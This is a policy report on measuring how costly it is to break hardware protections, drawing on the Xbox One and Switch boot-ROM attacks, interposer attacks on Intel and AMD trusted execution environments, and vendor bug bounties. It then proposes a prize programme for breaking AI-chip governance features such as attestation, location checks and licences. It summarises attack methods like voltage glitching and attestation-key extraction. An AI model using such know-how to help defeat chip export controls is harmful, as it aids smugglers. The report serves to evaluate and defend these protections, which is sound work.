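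Microsoft therefore protected the boot ROM heavily. It contains only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, and Microsoft added random delays, disabled the debugging outputs and confined parts of the code to their own areas of memory. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* wrote that outsiders had to read the code off the chip with an electron microscope, and that it turned out to have no bugs.

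### The break in March 2026

At the RE//verse conference in March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed a successful attack on the boot ROM. The attack, which he called Bliss, disturbs the supply voltage, as some of the attacks on the RP2350 do. It needs two faults during a single start-up. The first keeps the memory protection from switching on, and the second diverts the processor to the attacker's code. The attacker then controls every later layer and can decrypt games.

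According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, each fault works about 1% of the time, so both work together about once in 10,000 attempts. *The Xbox One's 13-year security run ends in a shower of sparks* (2026) puts the rate at one in a million. The attack takes one to 30 minutes, according to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, which fits the first figure better. To succeed in 30 minutes on average, an attacker would need between five and six attempts a second at one in 10,000, but more than 500 a second at one in a million.

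Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* reports that the owner has to solder a microcontroller to the console's main circuit board and remove some capacitors. The parts are cheap, but developing the attack took much longer than installing it. Gaasedelen began in early 2024, had never tried to induce a hardware fault, and wore out several memory chips during millions of automated restarts.

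Nobody has published his hours. Suppose he worked half-time for two years, or about 2,000 hours. At the assumed $150 an hour, the development cost was $300,000. If parts and labour for each console come to another $200, the average falls to Microsoft's $600 once someone modifies 750 consoles:

$300,000 / 750 + $200 = $600.

A business selling modified consoles could plausibly reach that number. Anyone setting a target for attack cost per device therefore needs to specify how many devices the attacker is expected to modify and whether the method is already public.

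Bliss works only on the original 2013 model. According to The CyberSec Guru, by the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on monitors that detect voltage faults, so even some consoles of the original design may resist it. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft presentation, lists protection against such faults as a feature of the later Xbox One X. No one has publicly broken the boot ROM in the One S, the One X or the newer Series models. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could also disturb the circuit that checks the monitors, but he has no plans to try.

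### The Switch and the PlayStation 4

Nintendo built its Switch console around a Tegra, a mobile processor from NVIDIA. On 23 April 2018, The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* reported that Kate Temkin, a member of a group developing alternative software for the Switch, had published an attack on the Tegra's boot ROM. The flaw was an ordinary programming error that an attacker could exploit through the USB port after forcing the device into a recovery mode (NIST's *CVE-2018-6242*). According to a paper by Temkin, quoted by Security Affairs, NVIDIA could make small corrections to the boot ROM at the factory but not after a device had left it.

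| | Xbox One, 2013 model | Nintendo Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 22 November 2013 | 3 March 2017 |
| First public break of any kind | Partial exploit, before 2026 | By April 2018 |
| First public break of the boot ROM | March 2026 | April 2018 |
| Time from launch to that break | More than 12 years | Under 14 months |
| Vendor's bounty | From January 2020, up to $20,000 | From launch day, $100 to $20,000 |

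Nintendo's and Microsoft's bounties had the same maximum payment but may have covered different kinds of flaws. Nintendo's terms included hardware flaws. Microsoft's *Announcing the Xbox Bounty program* (2020) invited reports on "the Xbox network and services", so a hardware researcher had little reason to expect payment for breaking the boot ROM.

Nintendo's bounty doesn't seem to have influenced Temkin much either. She reported the flaw to NVIDIA and Nintendo but said she had accepted no reward. According to Vice, researchers who took Nintendo's money had to give the company ownership of their work. That would have been awkward for someone building alternative software. The reward she turned down is almost no evidence of how much effort it took her to find the flaw.

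An attack can also be published well after it first succeeds. Another team, fail0verflow, had apparently found the same flaw and was waiting out a 90-day disclosure period that ended on 25 April 2018 (Softpedia's *An unpatchable flaw was found in Nvidia Tegra X1 chip*). It must have had the flaw by late January, less than 11 months after the Switch went on sale. SecurityWeek mentioned that other groups were believed to have it too. A smuggler would have even more reason than a console hacker to keep a working attack secret.

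The date a console was first broken can shift by years depending on what counts as a break. Someone who helped write an earlier Xbox One exploit, Collateral Damage, said in the Hacker News discussion that it wasn't a proper hack of the console because it didn't reach the host operating system, which controls the other software. But other people used the exploit to obtain decrypted games, which Microsoft had wanted to prevent.

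It is even harder to say when the PlayStation 4 was broken. Kotaku counts it as jailbroken by 2016, meaning that owners could remove its software restrictions. Chen said in 2019 that nobody had cracked it for piracy or cheating. Both could be right, since an owner who can run unapproved software can't necessarily play copied games. The console lasted less than three years if a jailbreak counts as a break, or nearly six years or longer if only piracy or cheating counts.

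### What survival time measures

The WhibOx organisers at least scored survival under fixed rules. Nobody organises the attacks on consoles, so the time a console survives depends on how many people try and how hard they work. On average,

survival time = hours of work needed / hours of work attackers spend per month.

The 2013 Xbox One's boot ROM went unbroken nearly eleven times as long as the Switch's. If attackers spent the same number of hours per month on each console, the Xbox One took about eleven times as much work to break. If they spent five times as many hours per month on the Switch, the Xbox One took about twice as much work. If they spent twenty times as many, it took less work than the Switch. Nobody recorded the hours, so all three are possible.

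The gap could also be due to chance. Under the constant-rate model, two equally strong consoles that received equal attention would show a gap this large about one time in six.

The details of the attacks are better evidence than the dates. Two teams apparently found the same programming error in the Switch's boot ROM independently, and it could be exploited without inducing a fault in the power supply. Gaasedelen needed two precisely timed faults and two years of work to defeat the Xbox One's boot ROM, which was therefore probably harder to defeat, though it's unclear by how much. The attacks are also weak evidence about NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which are different products from the Switch's Tegra chip.

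Gaasedelen started attacking the Xbox One about ten years after it went on sale, and he took roughly two years to break its boot ROM. The public record doesn't show how much work anyone had put into attacking the boot ROM before he started.

### Why few people may have tried

Since 2016, Developer Mode has let Xbox One owners install their own apps and emulators (programs that run games made for other consoles). *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues that this gave hobbyists a legal alternative to breaking the console's protections. The post puts the fee for Developer Mode at $19. Pirates also had less reason to attack the console, because nearly all its games were available for PCs. The PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by two to one, so a successful attack on Sony's console would have been useful to more people.

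The original Xbox of 2001 had no such option for hobbyists. Microsoft used one security system to keep out copied games, homemade software and the Linux operating system, which gave three groups a reason to break it (XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*). Developer Mode may have removed much of the hobbyists' motive without making the protection any stronger.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Developer Mode arrived more than two years after the console went on sale, so it can't explain the lack of breaks before then. It also didn't let anyone play copied games. The blog post's claim that few people tried to break the console is an inference from its market position, and the post gives no count of attackers or hours.

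Gaasedelen was interested in the challenge, in preserving old games and in repairing consoles, according to KitGuru. Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One by the time he broke its protection, so the protection had lasted long enough to prevent much damage to sales, which was Microsoft's purpose. A government might also be satisfied with twelve years of protection, since few AI chips are likely to matter for that long. But it couldn't count on such a delay for a chip that smugglers badly wanted to unlock.

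### Separating motive from strength

One way to separate the two is to find the same protection in products that people have different reasons to attack. The Tegra flaw comes close. It was present in chips that NVIDIA released more than two years before Temkin published it, but it became public within 14 months of the Switch's launch. Nintendo's choice of chip didn't weaken the older code, but it gave many more people a reason to examine it. This is only one case, and someone might have found the flaw at the same time even without the Switch.

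The opposite comparison holds motive constant and changes the protection. The 2013 Xbox One and its successors, the One S and One X, play largely the same games and offer the same Developer Mode, but only the original has a public boot ROM break. Microsoft's later defences may have helped, but the newer models may also remain unbroken because an attacker who wants to decrypt Xbox One games can now buy an old console instead. Similarly, if smugglers found one vendor's AI chip location check easy to remove, other vendors' checks might remain unbroken because nobody needed to attack them.

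A vendor's change of policy could provide a third comparison. According to the blog post, Microsoft later restricted Developer Mode, apparently under pressure from Nintendo over emulators, and interest in breaking the console returned. If several vendors made such changes at known dates and breaks regularly followed, one could estimate the effect of motive. That isn't possible with only one change and one break, separated by an unstated interval.

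Testing different vendors' AI chips with equal effort would avoid most of this guesswork. Waiting to see which chip is broken first would be cheaper but much less informative, especially before governance features become compulsory. Owners have little reason to defeat a location check they can decline to use. A check that has survived three years of voluntary use may therefore be no better proven than another vendor's new one.

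## Data-centre processors: cheap physical attacks that vendor bounties do not cover

In 2025, two groups of academic researchers defeated the memory protection of Intel's and AMD's data-centre processors with home-made equipment that cost less than $1,000. These processors commonly run the servers that house AI chips. The attacks allow a better comparison between vendors than the history of games consoles, because each group tried one method on both companies' products. The vendors' bounties would have paid nothing for these attacks, because the attacker has to open the server.

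### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a customer run a program on somebody else's server without trusting the other software there. The processor runs the program in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), encrypts whatever the program keeps in the server's memory, and attests to what is running.

| Technology | Vendor | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| SGX | Intel | One application, or part of one |
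| TDX | Intel | A virtual machine (a complete simulated computer, often one of several on a server) |
| SEV-SNP | AMD | A virtual machine |
| Confidential Computing | NVIDIA | Work on a GPU |

Governance features could use the same technology. For example, if NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent ran inside a protected virtual machine, the customer's software could no longer change the readings that the GPU hasn't signed. A usage report could get the same protection.

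The regulator would then depend on the attestation key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that on Intel's processors, a single program signed by Intel holds a key that identifies the machine as genuine. That key certifies a second key, which signs the attestation reports. A verifier follows the signatures back to Intel and checks that the machine's security updates are current. Anyone who extracts the machine's key can use an ordinary computer to sign a false report that will pass every check.

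### Attacks on the memory

Most of a server's memory is in modules that plug into the main circuit board, so data travels to and from the processor over exposed connections. Encryption is supposed to make this traffic useless to an eavesdropper. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's and AMD's server processors use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value until the key changes. An eavesdropper who works out which encrypted value stands for which piece of data can follow a secret calculation without the encryption key.

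Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs didn't have this weakness, because it varied the encryption with every write. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect a terabyte on servers.

All three attacks from 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail, both from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, only record the traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects it so that the processor reads or writes data in places the attacker controls. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a fourth attack, which needs no interposer.

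| Attack | Products affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including Intel attestation keys |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a program protected by AMD |
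| Attack of May 2026 | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | Software only | The secret seed behind the processor's attestation keys |

Specialists had expected such equipment to cost far more. Chuang and colleagues cite an estimate of about $170,000 from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020), but they built their own equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Under ENISA's scoring, this moves the equipment from the specialised class to the standard one, although the processors are no easier to attack than before.

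The prices in the table don't include labour, and none of the researchers seems to have published how many hours they worked. If each of the six people behind TEE.fail had spent 500 hours on it, the labour would have cost $450,000 at the assumed $150 an hour, several hundred times the price of the equipment.

The attack is quick to repeat. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post, gives a time of about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. Suppose a smuggler has 2,400 AI chips in 300 servers, and needs two hours per server to open it, fit the interposer and extract the key. That takes 600 hours of labour, which at $150 an hour costs $90,000, or $37.50 a chip.

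The smuggler may be able to spend even less per device, depending on how the regulator checks the reports. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, one extracted key is enough for all 2,400 chips. The smuggler has to attack every server only if the verifier keeps a list of individual processors and expects a report from each.

### One team, several vendors

TEE.fail is close to an equal-effort test because the same people applied the same method to recent Intel and AMD processors. It worked on both. AMD's newest chips have a feature that hides encrypted memory from other software on the server, but it did not stop an attacker who tapped the memory wires. A regulator can conclude that neither company's memory encryption keeps out a skilled hobbyist who owns the server, which the companies' bounties could not have shown because they do not cover such attacks.

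The results differed between the two vendors, though. On Intel's processors, the team extracted the key on which all attestation depends, but on AMD's it extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. That harms the program's owner but doesn't let anyone forge AMD's attestation.

This is more likely because the method suited Intel's design than because AMD's attestation is stronger. Intel's key-holding program keeps its data in the server's ordinary memory, where an interposer can observe it. AMD's attestation depends on a secret in the processor's fuses, whose contents don't travel over the memory wires.

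The 2026 attack targeted that secret directly. Its developers first ran their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, the small processor that handles security inside the chip, and then exploited weak access controls to read the seed. They used only software, on the older EPYC Milan generation. An attacker can repeat a software attack on hundreds of servers without opening any of them, so for a large consignment this could cost less than forging attestation on Intel with the interposer.

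AMD's attestation therefore looks stronger against one attack method and weaker against another. A fair comparison would require trying several methods on every vendor's current products and recording the hours spent on each.

Attackers could use the stolen keys to compromise NVIDIA's GPU Confidential Computing, as SecurityWeek reported, but Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from a GPU. They forged the main processor's attestation and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Users of the affected service would have believed that a protected GPU was handling their data when nothing was protected.

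A location check could withstand this trick if it required an answer from one particular GPU, signed with that GPU's own key. For a governance feature on NVIDIA's chips, the most important question is how much it costs to extract such a key, and none of these attacks shows that. They don't cover AMD's or Google's AI accelerators either.

### The vendors' reason, and who holds the machine

Intel and AMD don't regard the interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel said its memory encryption was never meant to stop attacks such as WireTap and Battering RAM, as it had stated in a 2021 paper, so it planned no CVE (the industry's standard identifier for a vulnerability). Intel (2025) took the same position on TEE.fail, which affects its processors up to the Xeon 6. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned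 no mitigations because SEV-SNP isn't designed to resist physical attacks.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and other software on the same server. The cloud company guards the building and has a reputation to lose. Stronger encryption would slow memory for every customer to stop an attack that few of them face.

Excluding physical attacks is a poor choice for a governance feature, because the company that guards the data centre may also be the attacker. Some blockchain services already have this problem. They let anyone's server join if it passes attestation, so that users don't have to trust its operator. Chuang and colleagues attacked several of these services. One, Secret Network, had a market value of $57 million and relied on a single master key that every participating server held, so the researchers needed to break into only one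 server to get it.

Vendors can't fix most of these weaknesses on processors they have already sold. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how existing chips encrypt memory. Intel's newer server processors do have an integrity mode that gives some protection against redirection attacks like Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a more thorough hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

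Intel instead advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. Since TEE.fail, some services have accepted only machines that they know are in a trusted data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest going further, with a list of approved individual processors.

That works for a blockchain service, but it is circular for a location check, because the regulator would have to know where the machine is before trusting the attestation meant to establish its location. Inspections could establish the location independently and make the attestation useful for other purposes, such as usage reports, but the regulator would then be paying for the inspections that the location check was supposed to replace.

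AMD sometimes acts on physical attacks. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published in December 2025, it accepted a report of an attack that needs physical access and released mitigations, even though it called the attack outside its threat model. It could do so because a firmware update was enough. The attacks a vendor excludes therefore include some that it can't cheaply fix, and a smuggler could go on using those for years.

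### What the bounties pay for

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all run their bounties through Intigriti, a company that handles reports for vendors. The table gives Intel's and AMD's terms as of April 2026. The exclusion listed for NVIDIA comes from its Intigriti programme page in June. NVIDIA's award and scope are less certain because they come from *NVIDIA Public Bug Bounty*, a third-party listing.

| | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
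|---|---|---|---|
| Top award for hardware | $100,000 | $30,000 | None listed |
| Top award for firmware | $30,000 | $15,000 | None listed |
| Top award for software | $10,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Data-centre hardware included | Processors and server products | EPYC 9004 and 9005 processors | None listed |
| Attacks that need an open case | No award | No award | No award if they need physical access |

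Intel's bounty excludes a category called "Owner-Attacker & Physical Access Attacks", which would include attacks by a smuggler with a consignment of AI chips. The detailed terms apply this category to firmware weaknesses, and a separate exclusion covers any attack that requires removing a screw. A researcher who extracts an attestation key with an interposer therefore earns no bounty from Intel or AMD.

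AMD also pays only for bugs in the products it names, which include neither its Instinct AI accelerators nor the EPYC Milan processors targeted by the 2026 software attack. NVIDIA's listed targets are all software, such as the developer tools for CUDA (its system for programming GPUs) and the Container Toolkit. Pwn2Own paid $50,000 for hacking the Container Toolkit. Intigriti has also announced private bounties for NVIDIA products, which may cover hardware, but outsiders can't see the terms. In September 2026, NVIDIA still stated on its own policy page that it had no bug bounty, presumably because it had not updated the page.

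Vendors base awards on severity scores, which may be low for the flaws a regulator cares about most. StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors, can give a server's operator full control of a customer's protected virtual machine. A government that distrusts the operator would consider this one of the most serious flaws, but it scored 3.2 out of 10 because the operator already has so much access. Under AMD's current terms, a hardware flaw with that score earns at most $2,000.

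AMD's terms also bar researchers from discussing a flaw without its written consent, even if AMD rules the report out of scope. Someone who submits a physical attack through the bounty could therefore end up with no payment and no right to publish. In a recent software case, AMD asked a researcher to keep quiet for 124 days about a flaw in its automatic updater, then refused a $10,000 award because the attacker had to intercept network traffic (SC Media, relaying TechRadar).

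Intel's top hardware award is more than three times AMD's, but it doesn't seem to attract many hardware reports. Bryant (2026) writes in *Breaking the Root of Trust* that 84% of the flaws that qualified for Intel's bounty in 2024 were in software and the rest in firmware. Intel itself found all 21 of the hardware flaws it fixed that year. Bryant, who runs Intel's incident response, presents this as a sign of good internal testing. But outsiders may also report few hardware flaws because finding them takes rare skills, as he notes, and researchers have to supply their own servers. Those who have the skills may be working on attacks that the bounty excludes.

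### Vulnerability counts as a comparison

Every year Intel publishes a security report that compares its vulnerability counts with its competitors'. The latest report (Intel, 2026) uses what Intel and AMD disclosed on their websites between 2023 and 2025. Here, "root of trust" means the security processor that checks a machine's firmware at start-up.

| Flaws disclosed, 2023–2025 | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
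| Confidential-computing firmware, found by the vendor | 36 | 26 |
| Confidential-computing firmware, found by outsiders | 19 | 5 |
| Root-of-trust firmware, found by the vendor | 72 | 12 |
| Root-of-trust firmware, found by outsiders | 13 | 0 |

Intel's headline claim is that AMD had 77% more flaws than Intel in confidential-computing firmware and seven times as many in the root of trust. Intel also says that outsiders found ten flaws in AMD processors released since the start of 2023, and one in Intel's.

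Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. If each flaw that outsiders found had been equally likely to be in either company's confidential-computing firmware, a split as uneven as 19 to 5 would occur less than 1% of the time. AMD's firmware may be weaker, but at least three other things affect the counts.

The vendors found most of these flaws themselves, 108 of AMD's 140 and 38 of Intel's 43. A company that hires more testers will usually report more flaws, and its products will be safer as a result. According to Intel, 2023 was AMD's first full year of publishing the flaws it had found internally, so some of AMD's total could be older flaws that it had only just begun to look for. The number of flaws found by outsiders is less affected by the vendors' own testing, and it is also lower for Intel, at 5 against AMD's 32. However, nobody knows how many hours outsiders spent on each company's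 products.

According to Intel, its security engines mainly authenticate firmware as the machine starts, while AMD's security processor also handles cryptography, random numbers and other jobs. Intel counted flaws in all of these functions. A component with more functions has more places for a flaw, so this difference also explains part of the sevenfold gap.

Disclosure policy has the largest effect on the attacks in this section. Intel assigned no CVE to WireTap or Battering RAM and called TEE.fail out of scope, so the three attacks probably add nothing to Intel's total. Seven months after TEE.fail became public, Bryant wrote that outsiders had found no successful attack on confidential computing or cryptographic boundaries in Intel's latest platforms. But in TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues had extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server. Bryant's statement is accurate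 only if it excludes attacks by someone with physical access to the machine.

A count also gives every flaw the same weight. EntrySign, which Google researchers disclosed in 2025, let attackers forge updates to the microcode, the low-level instructions inside AMD's processors. AMD had used the same secret key to check these updates on many processors, and in four generations that key was an example printed in a public US government standard. Attackers who had the key could forge updates for millions of chips, but EntrySign would count as one flaw, the same as a bug that affects a single rarely used model.

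Intel's figures for NVIDIA are older and more limited. According to Club386's *Intel blasts AMD and Nvidia for 2024 security vulnerabilities*, Intel's report on 2024 counted 18 flaws in NVIDIA's GPUs, all of high severity, and ten in Intel's own GPUs, one of them severe. NVIDIA probably publishes minor flaws less often, or the two companies rate severity differently, since NVIDIA's engineers are unlikely to make only serious mistakes.

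Even Intel's figures about itself are easy to misread. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel's own researchers had found 96% of the flaws the company addressed in 2024, but that figure must include flaws that Intel paid outsiders to report. TweakTown's *Intel's Security Report for 2024 says its products are more secure* describes the 96% as flaws found through Intel's "proactive product security assurance efforts", and adds that 53% of the 374 flaws had earned a bounty. Intel pays bounties only to outsiders, so its employees can't have been the first to find more than about 47%.

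## Rules, targets and prizes for a programme across AI chip vendors

Intel appears to have suspended its bounty that paid up to $100,000 for a hardware flaw. It gave no reason, and its remaining disclosure programme offers no rewards (Downing, 2026, *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*). A vendor can end its own bounty at any time, so a regulator who wants comparable evidence over several years needs a programme that no vendor controls.

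### What others have proposed

In January 2024, CNAS suggested a public prize as a first step. It also wanted CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to run bug bounties and hire attackers to test governance features. It linked this testing to sales by proposing that the Commerce Department consider a chip's security features when deciding which countries it could be sold to.

Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has offered $2 million to $10 million for work on such features, including attacks on them. It wants testers to examine new mechanisms as well as parts that many features would share, such as secure boot and key storage on NVIDIA's H100. Its ideal applicant would attack the hardware and also run several contests over time, with results that convince people without a technical background. Longview also wants prototypes of the offline-licensing designs that Kulp and colleagues published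 at RAND in 2024, which would give testers something to attack.

IFP's guarantee processor comes from a proposal called flexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, aim for a processor that resists tampering even by states and has an open design that outsiders can audit. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough. They argue that chipmakers rush new products out and compromise on security testing, and that buyers are poorly placed to notice. Hardware security researchers interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to stress-test their products.

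As far as public reports show, nobody has offered a prize for defeating the protections of AI chips from several vendors on equal terms. The closest contests in 2026 used AI tools on chip designs rather than finished chips. In May, entrants in IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* used language models to hide malicious changes in small benchmark circuits, or to find them. In July, Texas A&M University's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* had AI agents attack chip designs before manufacture.

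### Four breaks and their flags

In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel put up $1 million for attacks on its "sandbox", an isolated area for running untrusted code. It listed the results that counted, such as reading another customer's data, and paid at most $50,000 a report (ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*). A programme for AI chips should also define a break by its result and accept any method, because smugglers will use whatever works, which may not be a laser attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting to rely mostly on altered firmware and flaws in the licence check.

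| Break | Flag that proves it |
|---|---|
| Copy an attestation key | An ordinary computer signs a fresh random number as the chip, while the organiser holds the chip switched off |
| Report a false location | The regulator's server accepts a position at least 1,000 km from the chip |
| Run past an expired licence | The chip finishes a computation that the organiser issues after the expiry date |
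| Open an enclosure without trace | The entrant reads a number sealed inside, and inspectors can't tell which units someone has opened |

A false location report should count towards the location flag only if it is as precise as an honest one. Slowing a chip's replies makes its position less certain, and the possible area may grow to cover the whole globe. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests treating such a large area as a sign of tampering. Longview wants location checks accurate to 100 to 500 km, so a 1,000 km error would be well outside that range.

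O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter that can only go up, which prevents anyone from reusing an old licence, and a clock that the chip uses to determine when a licence has expired. An attacker might keep the chip running after its licence expires by turning back the counter, slowing the clock or bypassing the check entirely. The organiser has to be present for this test, because a contestant could otherwise produce the same answer on a rented chip elsewhere.

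To test the enclosure, the entrant would open and reseal five of ten identical units. Inspectors who don't know which five would then try to identify them. Their chance of picking all five correctly by guessing would be 1 in 252. The Los Alamos team judged for itself whether its tampering was visible, a weakness this test would avoid.

One attack may capture several flags. For example, a copied attestation key also defeats the location check, so the organiser should pay one prize for both and count a single break. Some chips will lack a feature that the contest targets. The organiser should record that feature as missing, since otherwise it will look like a feature that nobody could defeat. Until vendors sell chips with licences, the nearest substitute for attacking a licence is to make a chip start firmware that its vendor hasn't signed.

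The programme could use graded flags, as Apple does, to give researchers smaller awards for partial results, such as running code on the security processor or recovering part of a key.

### Chips, documents and a laboratory

The organiser should buy chips anonymously from ordinary resellers, so that vendors can't supply unusually well-made samples. At the assumed $30,000 each, 50 chips from each of three vendors would cost $4.5 million. Entrants should get the chips free, because otherwise the most expensive chip will attract the fewest attackers. A real attacker has to pay for chips, though, so the organiser should include the retail price of every ruined chip in the attack cost.

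Research units with the outer protections switched off would let people reach the inner protections sooner. But an attack should earn the prize only if it works on a retail unit, because a smuggler has to get through all the protections.

Vendors differ in how much they publish about their chips, and one that publishes more makes its chip easier to attack. A contest that ignored this would reward secrecy. The organiser should ask every vendor for the same documents, such as descriptions of the boot sequence and key storage, and give them to all entrants. If a vendor refuses, the organiser should report the results for its chip separately, because entrants had less information to start from.

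Many people capable of attacking these chips don't own a laser bench. Ledger's equipment for attacking the revised RP2350 cost about $250,000, and if each team had to buy its own, the prize would have to cover much of that. A shared laboratory with a laser, an ion beam and technicians, free to book by the week, would open the contest to software specialists and small university groups. The organiser should log each booking and record what it would have cost at commercial rates.

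### Equal prizes that rise together

The prize for a given break should open on the same day for every vendor's chip, start at the same amount, and rise at the same rate until someone claims it. An independent body should hold the money and judge the claims. No vendor should be able to add to the prize for its own chip or a rival's.

Even an opening prize of $250,000 would be unusual. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that companies rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. NVIDIA's public bounty still offered at most $15,000 in late November 2026.

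The Zero Day Initiative makes contestants disclose which company they represent and allows each company one registration. The same rules would suit this programme, along with a rule that a vendor's employees may attack a rival's chip but not their own employer's. Otherwise, an employee could plant a flaw and claim the prize for it.

A rising prize can end up higher than the amount that persuaded a team to start. Suppose a team starts when the prize reaches $500,000 and needs nine months. If the prize rises by $250,000 a quarter, it will be $1.25 million when the team finishes. The organiser should therefore record when each team started and when its attack first worked, as well as when it claimed the prize.

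### Records of who tried

Every entrant should log the hours each person worked, the equipment bought or hired, the chips ruined and the money spent on AI tools. AI spending would have been minor a few years ago. By 2026, AI tools could do most of a team's searching, so the hours alone would understate the resources needed to get its result.

Logs from teams that fail are as useful as the winner's, because they show whether anyone capable attacked a chip that survived. These teams have little reason to hand over their logs, so the organiser should pay them. A flat fee of $20,000 a year is better than an hourly rate, which would encourage people to inflate their hours.

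Planted flaws offer another check on the attackers. At the Hack@DAC contest in 2018, 54 teams looked for bugs that the organisers had deliberately put into open-source chip designs, some modelled on publicly reported flaws (*When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018)). An organiser of an AI chip contest could plant flaws in the firmware of the research units. If entrants find eight of ten planted flaws and four real ones, the estimated number of real flaws is

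4 / (8 / 10) = 5,

so they have probably missed about one. If they find only one of the ten, the survival of the rest of the firmware is little evidence of its strength. This assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Nobody can plant a flaw in the circuits of a finished chip either, so the method says nothing about resistance to a laser.

### Ten more chips

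After the first successful attack, the organiser should pay the winner separately to repeat the attack on ten new units. Paying a fixed $10,000 for each success and nothing for a ruined chip gives the winner a reason to work quickly and carefully. The organiser should record the time, materials and losses for each unit.

The first few units will take longest. If every doubling of the number completed cuts the time per unit by 20%, an attack that takes 30 hours on the first unit takes about 14 on the tenth and about an hour and a half on the ten-thousandth. The 20% figure is an assumption, but an organiser who averaged the times for the first ten units would probably overstate the time per unit for a large smuggler.

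Ten units are enough to distinguish a software attack that takes minutes from a physical one that destroys half the chips, but too few to measure the loss rate accurately. If the winner ruins one of the ten chips, the true loss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even if the winner ruins none, the rate could be as high as 26%, which would add about $10,500 to the cost of each successful attack. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 units without a loss, or nearly $1.8 million worth of chips. Vendors might be able to reduce this cost by supplying chips whose computing circuits are faulty but whose security circuits work.

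The winner's method may also be expensive even if a cheaper one exists. A smaller standing reward, say $100,000 for halving the per-device cost, would keep people looking for it.

### The same method on every vendor's chip

Contestants choose their own targets, so a popular chip may receive ten times as much attention as an obscure one. To correct for this, the organiser should hire one team to try each successful method on every other vendor's chip, spending the same number of hours on each.

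At the assumed $150 an hour, 2,000 hours of work would cost $300,000 per chip. If the team succeeds after 900 hours on a chip with an unclaimed prize of several million dollars, the regulator learns that adapting the attack cost about $135,000 in labour and that the prize went unclaimed for some reason other than that cost. If the team fails after the full 2,000 hours, the evidence is weaker, because under the constant-rate model it rules out only an average cost below about $100,000, and only for this method and a team with these skills.

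When a vendor revises a chip or its firmware, the team should first retry every known method. The prize should then reopen at the highest level that nobody claimed on the old version. Starting again from $250,000 would waste a year or more if the old version had resisted attack for a long time. The organiser should also record breaks that researchers publish outside the programme, such as Plin's.

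### Three vendors, one rising prize

Suppose a programme offers a separate prize for copying the attestation key from each of three vendors' chips. Each prize starts at $250,000 and rises by $250,000 a quarter. The prize for chip A is claimed in the third quarter, at $750,000, and the prize for chip B in the tenth, at $2.5 million. After four years, the prize for chip C has reached $4 million and nobody has claimed it.

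The claimed prizes give upper bounds on what a buyer would have had to pay for the attacks on A and B. The unclaimed prizes give lower bounds only if people had time to respond to them. If an attack takes a year to develop, the lower bound should be based on the prize offered four quarters earlier. If researchers also expected only an 80% chance of being paid for a working attack, the lower bounds fall by a further fifth.

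| | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | $750,000 | $2.5 million | None |
| Lower bound, allowing a year | None | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Lower bound, with an 80% chance of payment | None | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |

On these figures, an attack on B costs at least 1.6 times as much to develop as an attack on A, and an attack on C costs at least 3.2 times as much as an attack on A. The order of B and C is uncertain because C's lower bound is just below B's upper bound.

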